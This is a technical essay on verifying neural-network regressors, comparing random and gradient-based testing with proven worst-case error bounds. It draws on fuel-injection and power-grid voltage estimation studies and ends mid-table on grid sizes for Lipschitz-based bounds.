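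Testing a regular grid of points also soon becomes impractical as inputs are added. *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2004) calculates how many tests aircraft software would need if the grid divided each input's range into 20 intervals. Five inputs need about 4 million tests. Ten inputs need 1.67 × 10^13, which would take almost 10 days at 20 million tests per second, and twenty inputs would take over 400 billion years at that rate.

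### Random errors rarely line up

A linear model shows why adding more random tests helps so little:

f(x) = w1 x1 + … + wn xn + b

Let the input errors e_j be independent and uniform between −eps and eps. They change the output by the sum over j of w_j e_j. Each e_j has mean 0 and variance eps²/3, and the variances of independent terms add up, so the output change has

variance = (eps² / 3) × the sum over j of w_j²

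standard deviation = eps ‖w‖2 / √3

Here ‖w‖2 is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The earlier rule for linear networks gives the largest possible change:

worst case = eps ‖w‖1

The worst case is therefore √3 ‖w‖1 / ‖w‖2 standard deviations. If all n weights have the same magnitude, ‖w‖1 / ‖w‖2 is √n, so the worst case is √(3n) standard deviations, or about 17 for n = 100.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the worst case can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than eps. Random errors partly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs.

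Suppose a model averages the readings of 100 voltmeters, each accurate to within 0.5 volts. The average can be wrong by as much as 0.5 volts, but if the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, its standard deviation is only 0.029 volts. The chance that the average is at least 0.25 volts too high is then less than 2 × 10^−18, so no feasible number of random tests would find an error half as large as the worst case.

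The ratio depends on how evenly the model spreads its weight over the inputs. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove a related result for linear classifiers. For uniform noise to change the label with a small fixed probability, it must be larger than the smallest perturbation that can change the label by a factor of order ‖w‖1 / ‖w‖2. They also show that this factor approaches √(2n/π) for weights in a random direction, which would make the ratio above about 14 instead of 17 for 100 inputs. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is √3, and random tests soon come close to the worst case.

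The factor of 17 also depends on the errors being independent. If heat makes all 100 voltmeters read high by the same amount, their errors no longer cancel and the ratio again falls to √3. So the factor of 17 is not a reason to dismiss the worst case when the sensors share a source of error.

Franceschi and colleagues extend their result to networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the input, and their experiments on image classifiers support the extension. A regressor that is nearly linear over a narrow box should behave similarly. Wong and colleagues' fuel-injection network fits this pattern, since uniform noise raised its mean relative error only from 6.6 to 8.8 percent.

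Training on random noise does not reliably protect a network against damaging perturbations either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random pixel errors, then shifted each pixel of the test images according to the sign of the loss gradient. The classifiers misclassified 86 to 90 percent of these images, compared with 89 percent for a network trained without noise. Training on images perturbed by the gradient method reduced the figure to 18 percent.

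### What clean random tests prove

Suppose N random tests produce no error above a chosen tolerance. If the true probability of exceeding it is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / N

If N tests produce no failures, the failure probability p is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence, meaning that if p were any higher, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time. A thousand clean tests limit p to about 0.3 percent. Drug developers use the same rule when a trial shows no case of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of cases does not mean the drug is free of side effects.

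For the worked network and a tolerance of 0.3, the true failure probability is 1.2 percent, so 100 random tests have a 31 percent chance of finding no failures. An engineer who saw that result would correctly conclude that the failure probability is below 3 percent, but could not conclude that the error never exceeds 0.3.

The limit on p holds only for the distribution that produced the tests, and a sensor specification normally doesn't include a distribution. Suppose the first sensor always reads between 0.09 and 0.1 too high, and the second always reads between 0.09 and 0.1 too low. Both sensors stay within their limits, but every output is at least 0.36, so the probability of an error above 0.3 rises from 1.2 percent to 100 percent.

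Low error on held-out tests does not limit how large the error can be elsewhere. Three ReLUs can produce an output that is zero except for a narrow spike. Multiplying their output weights by 1,000 makes the spike 1,000 times taller but no wider, so test results stay the same if no test input falls within the spike.

The same calculation applies to the largest error seen in N random tests. With 95 percent confidence, at most about 3/N of the distribution exceeds it. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) start from a similar result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Because violations of such a bound could in principle be uncontrollably large, they add limits based on extreme value theory, which estimates a distribution's extremes from its largest or smallest samples. Their method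 uses sampled ranges for the hidden neurons to tighten linear bounds. It certifies perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as worst-case methods do, but with at least 99 percent confidence instead of certainty.

### The case for statistical verification

Many applications can tolerate a small chance of failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) argues that full formal verification is often neither necessary nor achievable, and that a failure probability is more informative than a single counterexample. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, 2019) argues that real inputs do not come from an adversary, so a requirement that allows no exceptions is too strong for practical networks.

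Plain sampling needs too many tests when failures are rare, so Webb and colleagues estimate the failure probability in stages. In the worked network, about 18.8 percent of the box gives an output above 0.2. A quarter of those inputs give more than 0.3, and a quarter of the remainder give more than 0.35. Multiplying the three fractions gives the 1.2 percent found above. The method estimates each fraction by keeping the samples above the current level, copying them, and moving the copies at random within the region above that level. A one-in-a-billion probability can then be estimated in nine stages of one in ten each. If the estimate falls below a preset minimum, the program stops and returns zero. This result is statistical and doesn't prove that no failures exist.

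Zakrzewski, who worked on aircraft fuel systems, proposes a stricter pass-or-fail test. The engineer first chooses an error limit, a failure probability q to rule out, and an acceptable risk r of being misled by a clean result. The network passes only if none of M random inputs exceeds the error limit, where

M ≈ ln(1/r) / q

With r = 0.05, this is the 3/N rule. Setting both q and r to 10^−9 requires about 2 × 10^10 tests, which take less than six hours at a microsecond each. A general sampling bound that also allows for observed failures would need about 10^19 tests, or more than 300,000 years at the same speed. A network with 200 inputs needs the same number of tests as one with two, although each test takes longer on a larger network.

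Zakrzewski supports the method by pointing out that a network that estimates fuel acts as a virtual sensor, and engineers already assess the reliability of physical sensors statistically. The aerospace industry also accepts random simulation for complex control algorithms. The reference model only approximates the aircraft, so even a perfect proof against it leaves some statistical uncertainty about the real system. Random tests can also cover a whole simulated control system with feedback, where the correct output at each moment may be unknown.

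These are good arguments for accepting a small failure probability, but meeting the target would take far more than six hours of testing. A network that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 estimates an hour, so a limit of 10^−9 failures per flight hour allows only about 2.8 × 10^−14 per estimate (Zakrzewski's published figure is ten times too high). With r still at 10^−9, the tests would take about 24 years on one processor.

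Filtering the output could allow a higher failure rate per estimate. If only three consecutive failures mattered, and failures were independent, a rate of about 3 × 10^−5 would be enough. But Zakrzewski acknowledges that consecutive inputs are not independent. Fuel levels and sensor biases change little in a tenth of a second, so one failure may well be followed by two more. Zakrzewski also expects regulators to resist probabilistic verification, since software verification has traditionally been deterministic.

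*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) makes the more general objection that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events. Whether this matters depends on the specification. If engineers know how sensor errors are distributed and the system can tolerate an occasional bad estimate, a failure probability may be what they need. But if they know only the limits on those errors, a statistical guarantee requires an assumption about the distribution that a worst-case guarantee doesn't.

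Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space, find regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and use the probabilities of those regions to compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. For the worked network, the linear bound from the previous section proves that the output is at most 0.35 in two thirds of the box. The failure probability under uniform errors is therefore at most one third, and dividing the remaining region further would bring this limit closer to 1.2 percent. The result still depends on the assumed distribution, but not on which samples were drawn.

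### Searching with gradients

A search can find large errors much faster than random testing by following the network's slope. Goodfellow and colleagues use a single step, moving every input by eps in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. This finds the exact worst case for a linear model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, take several smaller steps, so that the direction can change along the way. To maximise a regressor's output, each step is

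x_j ← clip(x_j + α_j × sign(∂f/∂x_j))

Here α_j is the step size, and "clip" moves any input outside the box to the nearest limit. Reversing the sign changes the search to one for the smallest output. Step sizes should differ when the limits do. Wong and colleagues take ten steps, each a quarter of the sensor's limit.

If this search starts at the worked network's nominal input, it never moves. Both neurons receive exactly zero there, where a ReLU has no unique slope. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin et al., 2021) explains that any slope from 0 to 1 is mathematically valid, but that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0. The computed gradient is therefore zero, and the search returns the nominal error of 0.05. A slope of 1 would give the gradient (3, −1), and one step of 0.1 would then reach the maximum at (0.6, 0.4).

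Starting from random points usually avoids this. With small steps, the outcome depends on which neurons are on at the start:

| Neurons on at the start | Share of the box | Where the search ends | Error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first, or both | 50% | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.35 |
| Only the second | 25% | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.15 |
| Neither | 25% | where it started | 0.05 |

The search stops at (0.6, 0.6) because the first neuron's input is again exactly zero. The point is not a local maximum, since lowering x2 would raise the output. Five random starts still have a 97 percent chance of finding the exact maximum, whereas 255 random tests have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one output above 0.35.

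Larger networks can have many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that other gradient-based methods would not do much better, but accept that isolated, much larger maxima may exist. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that an accurate estimate may take thousands of steps. Even a long search would miss the narrow spike described earlier, because the gradient outside the spike gives no sign of it.

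Even if the search misses the worst case, every error it finds is a lower bound on E, provided that the input lies in the box and the output calculation is correct. A point even slightly outside the box can have an error larger than E. For this reason, Ladner and colleagues stopped allowing tolerance on the inputs of counterexamples in the 2026 verification competition. They also recalculated each output with a fixed version of the reference software. Outputs that met the violation condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned points, but the organisers did not use them to penalise another tool's proof.

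### Bracketing the worst case

For the worked network, a successful gradient search gives a lower bound of 0.35, and CROWN gives an upper bound of 0.45. If the search had started only at the nominal input, the range would be 0.05 to 0.45. Most of that width would come from the poor search, but a reader could not tell this from the two bounds alone.

Lower and upper bounds on the worst case can be close even without an exact solution. For Wong and colleagues' network, the bounds were 43.9 and 50.1 percent, and the exact worst-case average was 45.6 percent.

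### Why test errors cannot exceed the verified maximum

Suppose an engineer verifies K cases. Case k has a perturbation box B_k, a reference value y_k, a worst-case error E_k and a verified upper bound U_k. Let t_k be a test input from B_k, compared with the same reference value. Since E_k is the largest error over the whole box and t_k is one point in it,

|f(t_k) − y_k| ≤ E_k ≤ U_k

This holds for every k, so taking the largest value of each term over all K cases gives

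largest test error ≤ largest E_k ≤ largest U_k

The same argument applies to any number of test inputs in each box. It also applies to averages, so the mean test error can't exceed the mean of the worst-case errors. A verified maximum above the largest test error is therefore not by itself evidence that the network is unreliable. The size of the difference is informative, although part of it may come from a loose upper bound.

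Both conditions in the proof are necessary. If the engineer verifies ten operating conditions but tests 1,000, the largest test error may come from a box the engineer did not verify. The test error can also exceed the verified maximum if the two use different reference values. In the worked network, the verified output deviation is 0.4, measured from the unperturbed output of 0. The error at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.45 when measured from a reference value of −0.05.

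When both conditions hold, a test error above the verified maximum reveals a mistake in the verification. In an earlier example, a neuron limit that was too narrow led the solver to return a maximum output of 0.3 instead of 0.4. Since 4.7 percent of the box gives an output above 0.3, 63 random tests would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the mistake. The competition tool ACT includes a similar check, which compares sampled runs of a network with the bounds ACT has computed. The check doesn't catch every mistake, as ACT was still penalised for ten answers.

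## Measured gaps in grid state estimation and fuel injection

A verified maximum can't be lower than the largest error found by testing the same input boxes, but it may be slightly or many times higher. Two studies measured this gap on regressors designed for real equipment. Wong and colleagues (2020) used a network that estimates fuel injection for an engine controller, and Azimian and colleagues (2023) used their grid-voltage estimator.

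### A grid with few sensors

A distribution grid carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. Its operator needs to know the voltage at every node, a point where lines or customers connect, but usually has only a few sensors. The sensors in the 2023 study are micro-phasor measurement units, which measure the magnitude and angle of voltages and currents at one place, at precisely known times.

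A handful of readings doesn't determine all the other voltages, because different patterns of demand can produce the same readings. Training minimises mean squared error, so the ideal output is the average of all the voltages that fit the readings, weighted by their probability. Suppose a node is at 0.98 of its rated voltage half the time and at 1.00 the other half, with identical readings in both cases. The best estimate is 0.99, which is always wrong by 0.01, even with perfect sensors. More training can't remove this part of the worst-case error E.

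Azimian and colleagues generated their data by simulation. Starting from records of customers' electricity use, they calculated how power would flow through the grid. Each solution gave the voltage at every node, which served as the reference value, and the exact readings at the sensors, to which they added errors. Moshtagh and Pal (2023), in *Distrbution System State Estimation*, describe a public data set for a 34-node feeder made in this way from hourly smart-meter data. (A feeder is a line from a substation, together with its branches.)

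The study's first test system was a modified standard 34-node feeder with three small generators and three sensors. The network had two hidden layers of 30 ReLUs each, with batch normalisation. Based on a sensor accuracy of 0.05 percent total vector error, the study limited perturbations to 0.05 percent on each magnitude and 0.025 degrees on each angle. The solver Gurobi then found the largest and smallest value of each output over each perturbation box.

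The largest data set had 12,500 simulated operating conditions. Azimian and colleagues trained the network on 80 percent of them and kept the other 2,500 for testing and verification. They report results for phase A, one of the grid's three phases, which is present at 30 of the 34 nodes. The phase A magnitudes alone require two optimisation problems per node for each condition, or 150,000 in total.

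### Verified and test error at each node

For each node, Azimian and colleagues compared the largest error on the test data with the largest verified error over the boxes. The verified error was higher at all 30 nodes. The error axis in their plot ends at 0.0035 per unit, so even the verified errors are below about 0.35 percent of the rated voltage.

The ordering proof guarantees the direction of this difference, so only a mistake in the verification could have reversed it. They nevertheless present the direction as evidence that test data can give a false sense of security. The size of the gap is the informative result, but for this feeder they show it only as the distance between two plotted lines.

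The researchers also repeated the analysis with 7,500 and 10,000 conditions. The verified errors fell as the data set grew, with a smaller improvement at each step, and they concluded that 12,500 conditions were enough. Verifying more boxes cannot lower the largest error of a fixed network, so the fall must come mainly from the networks, which had more training data each time. The levelling-off supports the conclusion for training, since it suggests that further data would not have improved the network much, but it doesn't show that 2,500 test conditions represent everything the feeder might do.

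### How bad the sensors would have to be

Azimian and colleagues also solved the inverse problem: how large must the input error be before the estimated voltage is wrong by 1 percent? The answers for the 30 nodes fall into three groups:

| Nodes | Smallest perturbation that causes a 1% error |
|---|---|
| 14 nodes: node 832 and the part of the feeder beyond it | 0.82% to 0.97% |
| 6 nodes elsewhere | 3.5% to 10.6% |
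| 10 nodes elsewhere | none found |

The lowest value, 0.8169 percent at node 890, is about 16 times the permitted sensor error. Based on these figures, sensors that meet their specification can't cause a 1 percent error in any phase A magnitude under the conditions examined.

One of the three sensors is at node 832, and for the 14 nodes there and beyond, an input error of nearly 1 percent produces an output error of 1 percent. We would expect this if the network mostly passed that sensor's voltage reading on to the nodes near it. If so, the accuracy of the estimates for almost half the feeder depends largely on this one sensor's accuracy.

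### A real feeder with one sensor

The second test system was a real feeder in a large US city, with 766 rooftop solar installations and a single sensor where the feeder leaves the substation. For each of the 642 nodes on phase A, Azimian and colleagues subtracted the largest test error from the largest verified error. The gap was at least 0.00006 per unit at every node. It was at most 0.00026 at 188 nodes and ranged up to 0.00086 at the other 454.

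These gaps are small, since at a 120-volt outlet 0.00006 per unit is about 0.007 volts and 0.00086 is about 0.1 volts. The sensor's magnitude limit is 0.05 percent, or about 0.0005 per unit, so the gaps range from roughly an eighth of that limit to less than twice it. They are unlike the errors of image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after a tiny change to the image.

The difference alone doesn't show how misleading the test was, because a gap of 0.0006 matters more if the test error is 0.0002 than if it is 0.01. The inverse problem partly addresses this by finding the smallest input error that causes a given output error. For this feeder, the researchers chose a stricter output tolerance of 0.2 percent and found that an error that large requires an input error of at least 5.4 percent, which is 108 times the sensor limit. At 527 of the 642 nodes, they found no perturbation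 that caused it.

If that is correct, every verified error at the sensor limit is below 0.002 per unit. At a node with a gap of 0.0006, the test error must then be below 0.0014, so the verified error is at least 1.4 times the test error.

### Two results that are hard to reconcile

The 5.4 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the gaps, which exceed 0.0006 per unit at some nodes. For such a node, the test input and the worst input both lie in the box that contains the worst error, so their magnitudes differ by at most 0.1 percent, yet their outputs differ by more than 0.0006. If the error kept growing at that rate, it would reach 0.002 at an input error of about 0.3 percent, not 5.4 percent.

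Both results could still be right. The network's output might flatten just outside the box, or the two analyses might perturb different inputs, since Azimian and colleagues state the smallest perturbation as a percentage of the magnitude and don't explain how they treat the angles. It's also possible that the wider search wrongly excluded some inputs. Azimian and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so the 5.4 percent figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

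The 34-node results don't have this problem. There, an output error of 1 percent requires an input error of nearly 1 percent, so a sensor error of 0.05 percent should add about 0.0005 per unit, which is consistent with verified errors below 0.0035.

### Weak points in the guarantee

Several choices in the study could have excluded inputs from the search, but none could have made the solver return an error that the network can't produce. The measured gaps are therefore credible lower limits on the true gaps, but they are less reliable as the upper limits on error that a guarantee requires.

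**Fixed neurons.** Azimian and colleagues fixed neurons that never switched during training, so the true worst-case error may be higher than the verified one. In the inverse problem, the restricted search could have missed the smallest perturbation, so the true minimum may be lower than the reported one. The risk is also greater in the inverse problem, because the fixed neurons probably won't switch when a familiar input changes by 0.05 percent, but they might when it changes by 5 or 10 percent.

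The printed formulas for the neuron limits don't include batch normalisation, and leaving it out could make the second hidden layer's limits too narrow. The formulas closely resemble those of Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, whose network had no batch normalisation, which may explain the omission. The journal version of the study, *Analytical Verification of Performance of Deep Neural Network* (Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues, 2023), has the same formulas.

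The code may be correct even if the formulas are not. The verified errors exceeded the test errors at every node, which might not have happened if the limits were badly wrong. The limits also cover the full input range, so they are much wider than necessary for the narrow boxes, and this slack could make up for the missing step. Neither point proves that the second layer's limits are safe.

**Inputs outside the training range.** The same formulas assume that every scaled input lies between 0 and 1, the range of the data. That is reasonable for errors of 0.05 percent but doubtful for errors of several percent. If a measured voltage varied between 0.98 and 1.02 per unit in the data, an error of 5.4 percent could take any reading outside that range. The neuron limits might then be too narrow and exclude the inputs that cause large errors. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis avoid this by constraining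 their inputs to lie between 0 and 1. But "none found" would then mean only that no perturbation that keeps the inputs within the training range causes the error.

If the magnitude is exact, the sensors' specification allows an angle error of 0.0005 radians, or about 0.0286 degrees. The angle limit of 0.025 degrees is about 13 percent narrower, so the guarantee doesn't cover some readings from sensors that meet their specification. If the network is nearly linear over the box, widening the limit to 0.0286 degrees would raise the angles' contribution to the output deviation by about 15 percent.

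The journal version gives the angle limit as 0.05 percent instead. A percentage of an angle has no fixed meaning, because the angle depends on an arbitrary reference direction. If the figure stands for 0.0005 radians, it matches the specification.

Azimian and colleagues write that, once the maximum output error is known, one can say "with certainty" that no input error within the limits, whatever its distribution, will cause a larger one. They are right that the distribution doesn't matter, which is useful because most studies of grid estimation assume Gaussian noise and real sensor noise may not be Gaussian. However, the certainty applies only to the operating conditions the solver examined.

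The verified boxes are tiny compared with the range of possible inputs. If a network had six inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each box were 0.01 wide in every direction, 2,500 boxes would fill at most 2.5 billionths of that range. Coverage of real operating conditions is better than that, because they are concentrated in a small part of the range, but tomorrow's combination of sunshine and demand will almost certainly lie outside every verified box.

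### A virtual fuel sensor

The earlier study, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, examines a smaller network and reports much fuller results. The network is a virtual sensor that estimates how much fuel an engine received during an interval, using a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. Errors in the estimate affect fuel efficiency and engine safety.

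The network has only one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs because it has to run on an engine controller. Wong and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000. They allowed an error of up to 1 percent in each reading from the first sensor and up to 0.1 percent in the reading from the second, based on the noise they observed.

They then measured the mean relative error on the same 1,000 examples in five ways:

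| Measurement | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| Test data without added noise | 6.61% |
| Uniform random noise, averaged over 1,000 draws | 8.76% |
| Ten-step gradient search | 43.88% |
| Exact worst case from a MILP solver | 45.63% |
| Upper bound from the dual method | 50.09% |

The worst-case average is almost seven times the test error. Random noise adds about 2 percentage points, while the most damaging noise within the same limits adds 39. Testing only with random noise would have shown about one eighteenth of the possible increase, while the gradient search found nearly all of it.

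Solving all 1,000 examples exactly took 15 to 20 minutes, or about a second each, so there is little reason to use an approximation for a network of this size.

These gaps aren't directly comparable with those in the grid study because Wong and colleagues compare two averages, whereas Azimian and colleagues compare two maximums. The largest test error is already the worst of 2,500 test cases, so one would expect a smaller proportional gap above it.

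The overall average also hides large differences between fuel quantities. The exact worst-case error averages 125.43 percent for quantities below 0.2 of the maximum, compared with 15.14 percent for quantities from 0.8 to 1. Most of this difference comes from dividing by the true quantity, since the absolute error is similar in all five ranges. Multiplying each average by the midpoint of its range gives an absolute error of roughly 0.12 to 0.15 of the maximum quantity. The published tables don't give the largest error on any single example.

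### Training against the bound

Wong and colleagues next trained a network to have a smaller worst-case error. Ordinary training minimises the squared error at each training input, (f(x) − y)². Their robust loss replaces this error with the earlier bound on the squared error over the whole box, which is the larger of (l − y)² and (u − y)². The dual method computes the output bounds l and u from the network's weights, and these bounds change smoothly with the weights almost everywhere, so gradient descent can reduce the robust loss.

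The worked network from earlier sections shows the difference. Its reference value is 0.05, its unperturbed output is 0, and the dual method proves that its output stays between 0 and 0.5. The ordinary loss is 0.05² = 0.0025, so ordinary training would correct almost nothing. The robust loss is 0.45² = 0.2025. The true worst squared error is 0.35² = 0.1225, and the remaining 0.08 of the robust loss comes from slack in the bound.

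Training can reduce the robust loss by lowering the true worst case or by changing the weights so that the bound becomes tighter. The results show both effects:

| Measurement | Standard training | Training with random noise | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 6.61% | 6.79% | 10.78% |
| Random noise | 8.76% | 7.86% | 10.89% |
| Gradient search | 43.88% | 33.38% | 16.40% |
| Exact worst case | 45.63% | 35.07% | 16.51% |
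| Dual bound | 50.09% | 40.29% | 16.84% |

Robust training cut the exact worst-case error by almost two thirds and reduced the gap between that error and the dual bound from 4.46 percentage points to 0.33. For the robust network, the quick dual bound is accurate enough that the exact solver is almost unnecessary.

The robust network has a higher error on ordinary data than the standard network, 10.78 percent compared with 6.61. The standard network is also more accurate under random noise. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often damaging combinations of sensor errors occur, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuel sensor may never encounter the worst case in practice.

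If a fraction p of the estimates are made under the worst possible noise and the rest under random noise, the robust network has the lower average error only when p is above about 7 percent. It has a lower average error than the network trained on random noise only when p is above about 14 percent. Robust training is therefore hard to justify here if the aim is a low average error. It makes more sense if users need the guarantee, or if harm grows faster than the error.

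Training with random noise deserves more attention than the study gives it. It raised the test error by only 0.18 percentage points and lowered the exact worst-case error by more than 10 points, a much better result than Goodfellow and colleagues got with noisy images. The worst-case error was still twice as high as with robust training.

### Protecting the larger injections

Accuracy usually matters more for larger injections, so Wong and colleagues also trained a network with a combined loss:

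0.8 × (mean squared error on all examples) + 0.2 × (robust loss on examples with true quantities from 0.6 to 1)

Training on all the examples keeps the network accurate overall, while the second term lowers the worst case only where it matters most. The table gives the test error followed by the exact worst case:

| True fuel quantity | Standard | Robust | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 15.96% / 125.43% | 19.79% / 34.52% | 14.33% / 107.48% |
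| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.87% / 19.82% | 7.32% / 10.41% | 3.24% / 11.97% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2.53% / 15.14% | 6.76% / 9.05% | 2.78% / 9.03% |
| All | 6.61% / 45.63% | 10.78% / 16.51% | 6.53% / 35.55% |

For large injections, the targeted network is almost as accurate on test data as the standard network, and its worst-case error is nearly as low as the robust network's. It lacks most of the robust network's protection for small injections, where its worst-case error still averages more than 100 percent.

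This is the most practical result in the study. It suggests that much of the accuracy loss in robust training came from trying to protect every example, including those where relative error is hardest to control. An engineer who can specify which outputs matter may be able to avoid some of this loss.

Wong and colleagues say in their abstract that the targeted network has "at most 10.69% relative error" for quantities from 0.6 to 1. This figure is an average, and it lies between the averages for the two halves of that range, 11.97 and 9.03 percent. Individual errors can be higher, although "at most" suggests a limit on every estimate.

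The protected range also refers to the true quantity of fuel, which isn't available to the engine controller. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the targeted network's worst-case error averages 20.91 percent. With an error of that size, a true quantity of 0.55 could produce an estimate of about 0.66. An estimate of 0.66 therefore doesn't ensure that the better guarantee applies.

### What newer tools have changed

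Both studies used networks small enough for a general-purpose MILP solver. Since then, researchers have made verification less laborious and extended it to larger networks.

Engineers no longer have to derive neuron limits by hand, because current verifiers read a trained network from a standard file and compute the limits. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes several networks with batch normalisation, so the leading tools have to handle it. Automating the calculation removes one likely source of the doubt about the grid study's formulas, although the tools can also have bugs.

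Separate optimisation problems for every node are also no longer necessary. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes how to add ReLU layers to a network so that its final output is the worst of many possible violations. The larger of two numbers can be written with a single ReLU:

max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b)

Repeating this in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, finds the largest number in any list. The 642 phase A magnitudes on the large feeder can each be too high or too low, which gives 1,284 possible errors. Eleven rounds reduce these to the largest one, which a verifier can then bound directly. The combined problem is harder than any of the separate ones, but there is only one per operating condition.

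Neural network verifiers can also search for a maximum, as MILP solvers do. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents α,β-CROWN as a tool for optimisation problems as well as yes-or-no questions. The verifier uses branch and bound on a GPU for both.

Methods for robust training have changed more than those for exact verification. Most now use interval arithmetic instead of the dual bounds of Wong and colleagues, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that interval bounds are at the core of all recent leading methods. Interval bounds take little computation, but they are looser. For the worked network, they give an upper limit of 0.6 instead of 0.5, which raises the robust loss from 0.2025 to 0.3025. However, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites evidence that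 tighter bounds don't necessarily lead to better training.

Training with loose bounds can constrain a network too much and reduce its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Newer methods reduce this effect by propagating smaller boxes or by including errors found by gradient search in the loss. Researchers have developed and tested these methods mostly on image classifiers, so the benefit for a small fuel sensor is uncertain.

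Giraud and colleagues offer more direct evidence from power grids. They train networks to find the cheapest safe way to run a grid for given loads. One design predicts the voltage at every node, and the generator settings follow from those voltages. The quantity they bound is how far the result breaks an operating limit, rather than the error in a voltage estimate. They added CROWN's bounds to the training loss, starting with the voltage and current limits and adding the generator limits later. For a 793-node grid, they compared a network of this design trained with the bounds and one trained without them, over the full range of loads:

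| Largest violation of generators' active-power limits (per unit) | Ordinary training | Training with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| On test data | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Verified upper bound | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The test results are almost identical, but the verified bounds differ by a factor of about 800. Most of that difference probably doesn't reflect the networks' real worst cases. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large bounds to loose relaxations and to time limits that stopped the search early. The ordinary network's true worst violation could be anywhere between 0.75 and 3,820. This makes the gap between test error and a verified bound much harder to interpret than in the fuel study, where an exact solution shows how much of the gap is real error and how much comes from a loose bound.

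Training this network with bounds took 42 percent longer. It brought the cost of the chosen settings closer to the optimum, but the network's power flows matched actual demand less well at individual nodes. For reactive power, the match fell from 81.7 to 72.0 percent.

New grid estimators may lack a worst-case guarantee. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) tests its estimator with three levels of Gaussian noise and with grossly wrong readings. At high noise, the estimator's errors spread less than those of two conventional methods, but its performance with several grossly wrong readings at once is unknown.

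## Worst-case error over a whole input range

Verifying a regressor only within boxes around recorded cases leaves most of its operating range unverified. A guarantee for the whole range requires the correct output at every point, including points that nobody has measured, so the reference values must come from a known function or a model.

In aircraft fuel gauging, the model starts from the state of the tank, s. This is the set of physical quantities that determine both the sensor readings and the amount of fuel, such as the aircraft's two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the acceleration. Let m(s) be the readings that perfect sensors would give in that state, and g(s) the true fuel mass. The worst-case error over a range S of states is

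E = the maximum over s in S and over e of |f(m(s) + e) − g(s)|

subject to |e_j| ≤ eps_j for every sensor j

Each state still has its own perturbation box, centred on m(s), and the maximum covers all these boxes together.

The worked network, f(x) = 2 max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), shows how much the wider range can matter. Suppose that exact sensors measure s1 and s2 directly and that the true value is g(s) = 0.05 + s1 − s2, as in an earlier example. The error simplifies to

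f(s) − g(s) = |s1 − s2| + max(0, s1 + s2 − 1) − 0.05

The network's output error never exceeds 0.15 when both inputs are within 0.1 of 0.5. If both inputs can range from 0 to 1, the error reaches 0.95, for instance at (1, 0), where the network outputs 2 and the true value is 1.05.

### Test points and a limit on slope

In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent application filed in 1999, Zakrzewski proposed a way to bound this maximum. Zakrzewski argues that a trained network is a fixed function, however unpredictable its training was, so certifying it should be no harder than certifying a lookup table, which the aircraft industry already accepted. However, a network's output can rise above its values at the test points, whereas a table interpolates between its stored entries and never exceeds the largest of them. Zakrzewski limits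 this rise with a Lipschitz constant K, calculated from the network's weights.

With one input, take two neighbouring test points a distance Δ apart, where the function has the values y1 and y2. Since its slope never exceeds K, it can't climb faster than that from either side. The two steepest possible climbs meet at

highest possible value = (y1 + y2) / 2 + K Δ / 2

The formula for the lowest possible value is the same, except that KΔ / 2 is subtracted instead of added. If y1 is 0.30, y2 is 0.34, K is 4 and Δ is 0.1, the function stays between 0.12 and 0.52. Reducing Δ to 0.01 with the same two values narrows the range to between 0.30 and 0.34. With more inputs, the test points form a grid of rectangular cells. The formula then averages the values at all the corners of a cell and replaces Δ / 2 with a typical distance to the corners. The bound for the whole range is the most extreme bound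 found in any cell.

Zakrzewski uses a sharper version for the error f − g. It measures the slope of the error at each corner, so it needs a worst-case bound only on how fast that slope can change. The part of the margin that comes from this bound shrinks with the square of the spacing. The method suits smooth activations such as tanh, but not ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1.

Like the test grids described earlier, these grids grow exponentially with the number of variables:

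| Variables | 21 points per axis | 41 points per axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 41 |
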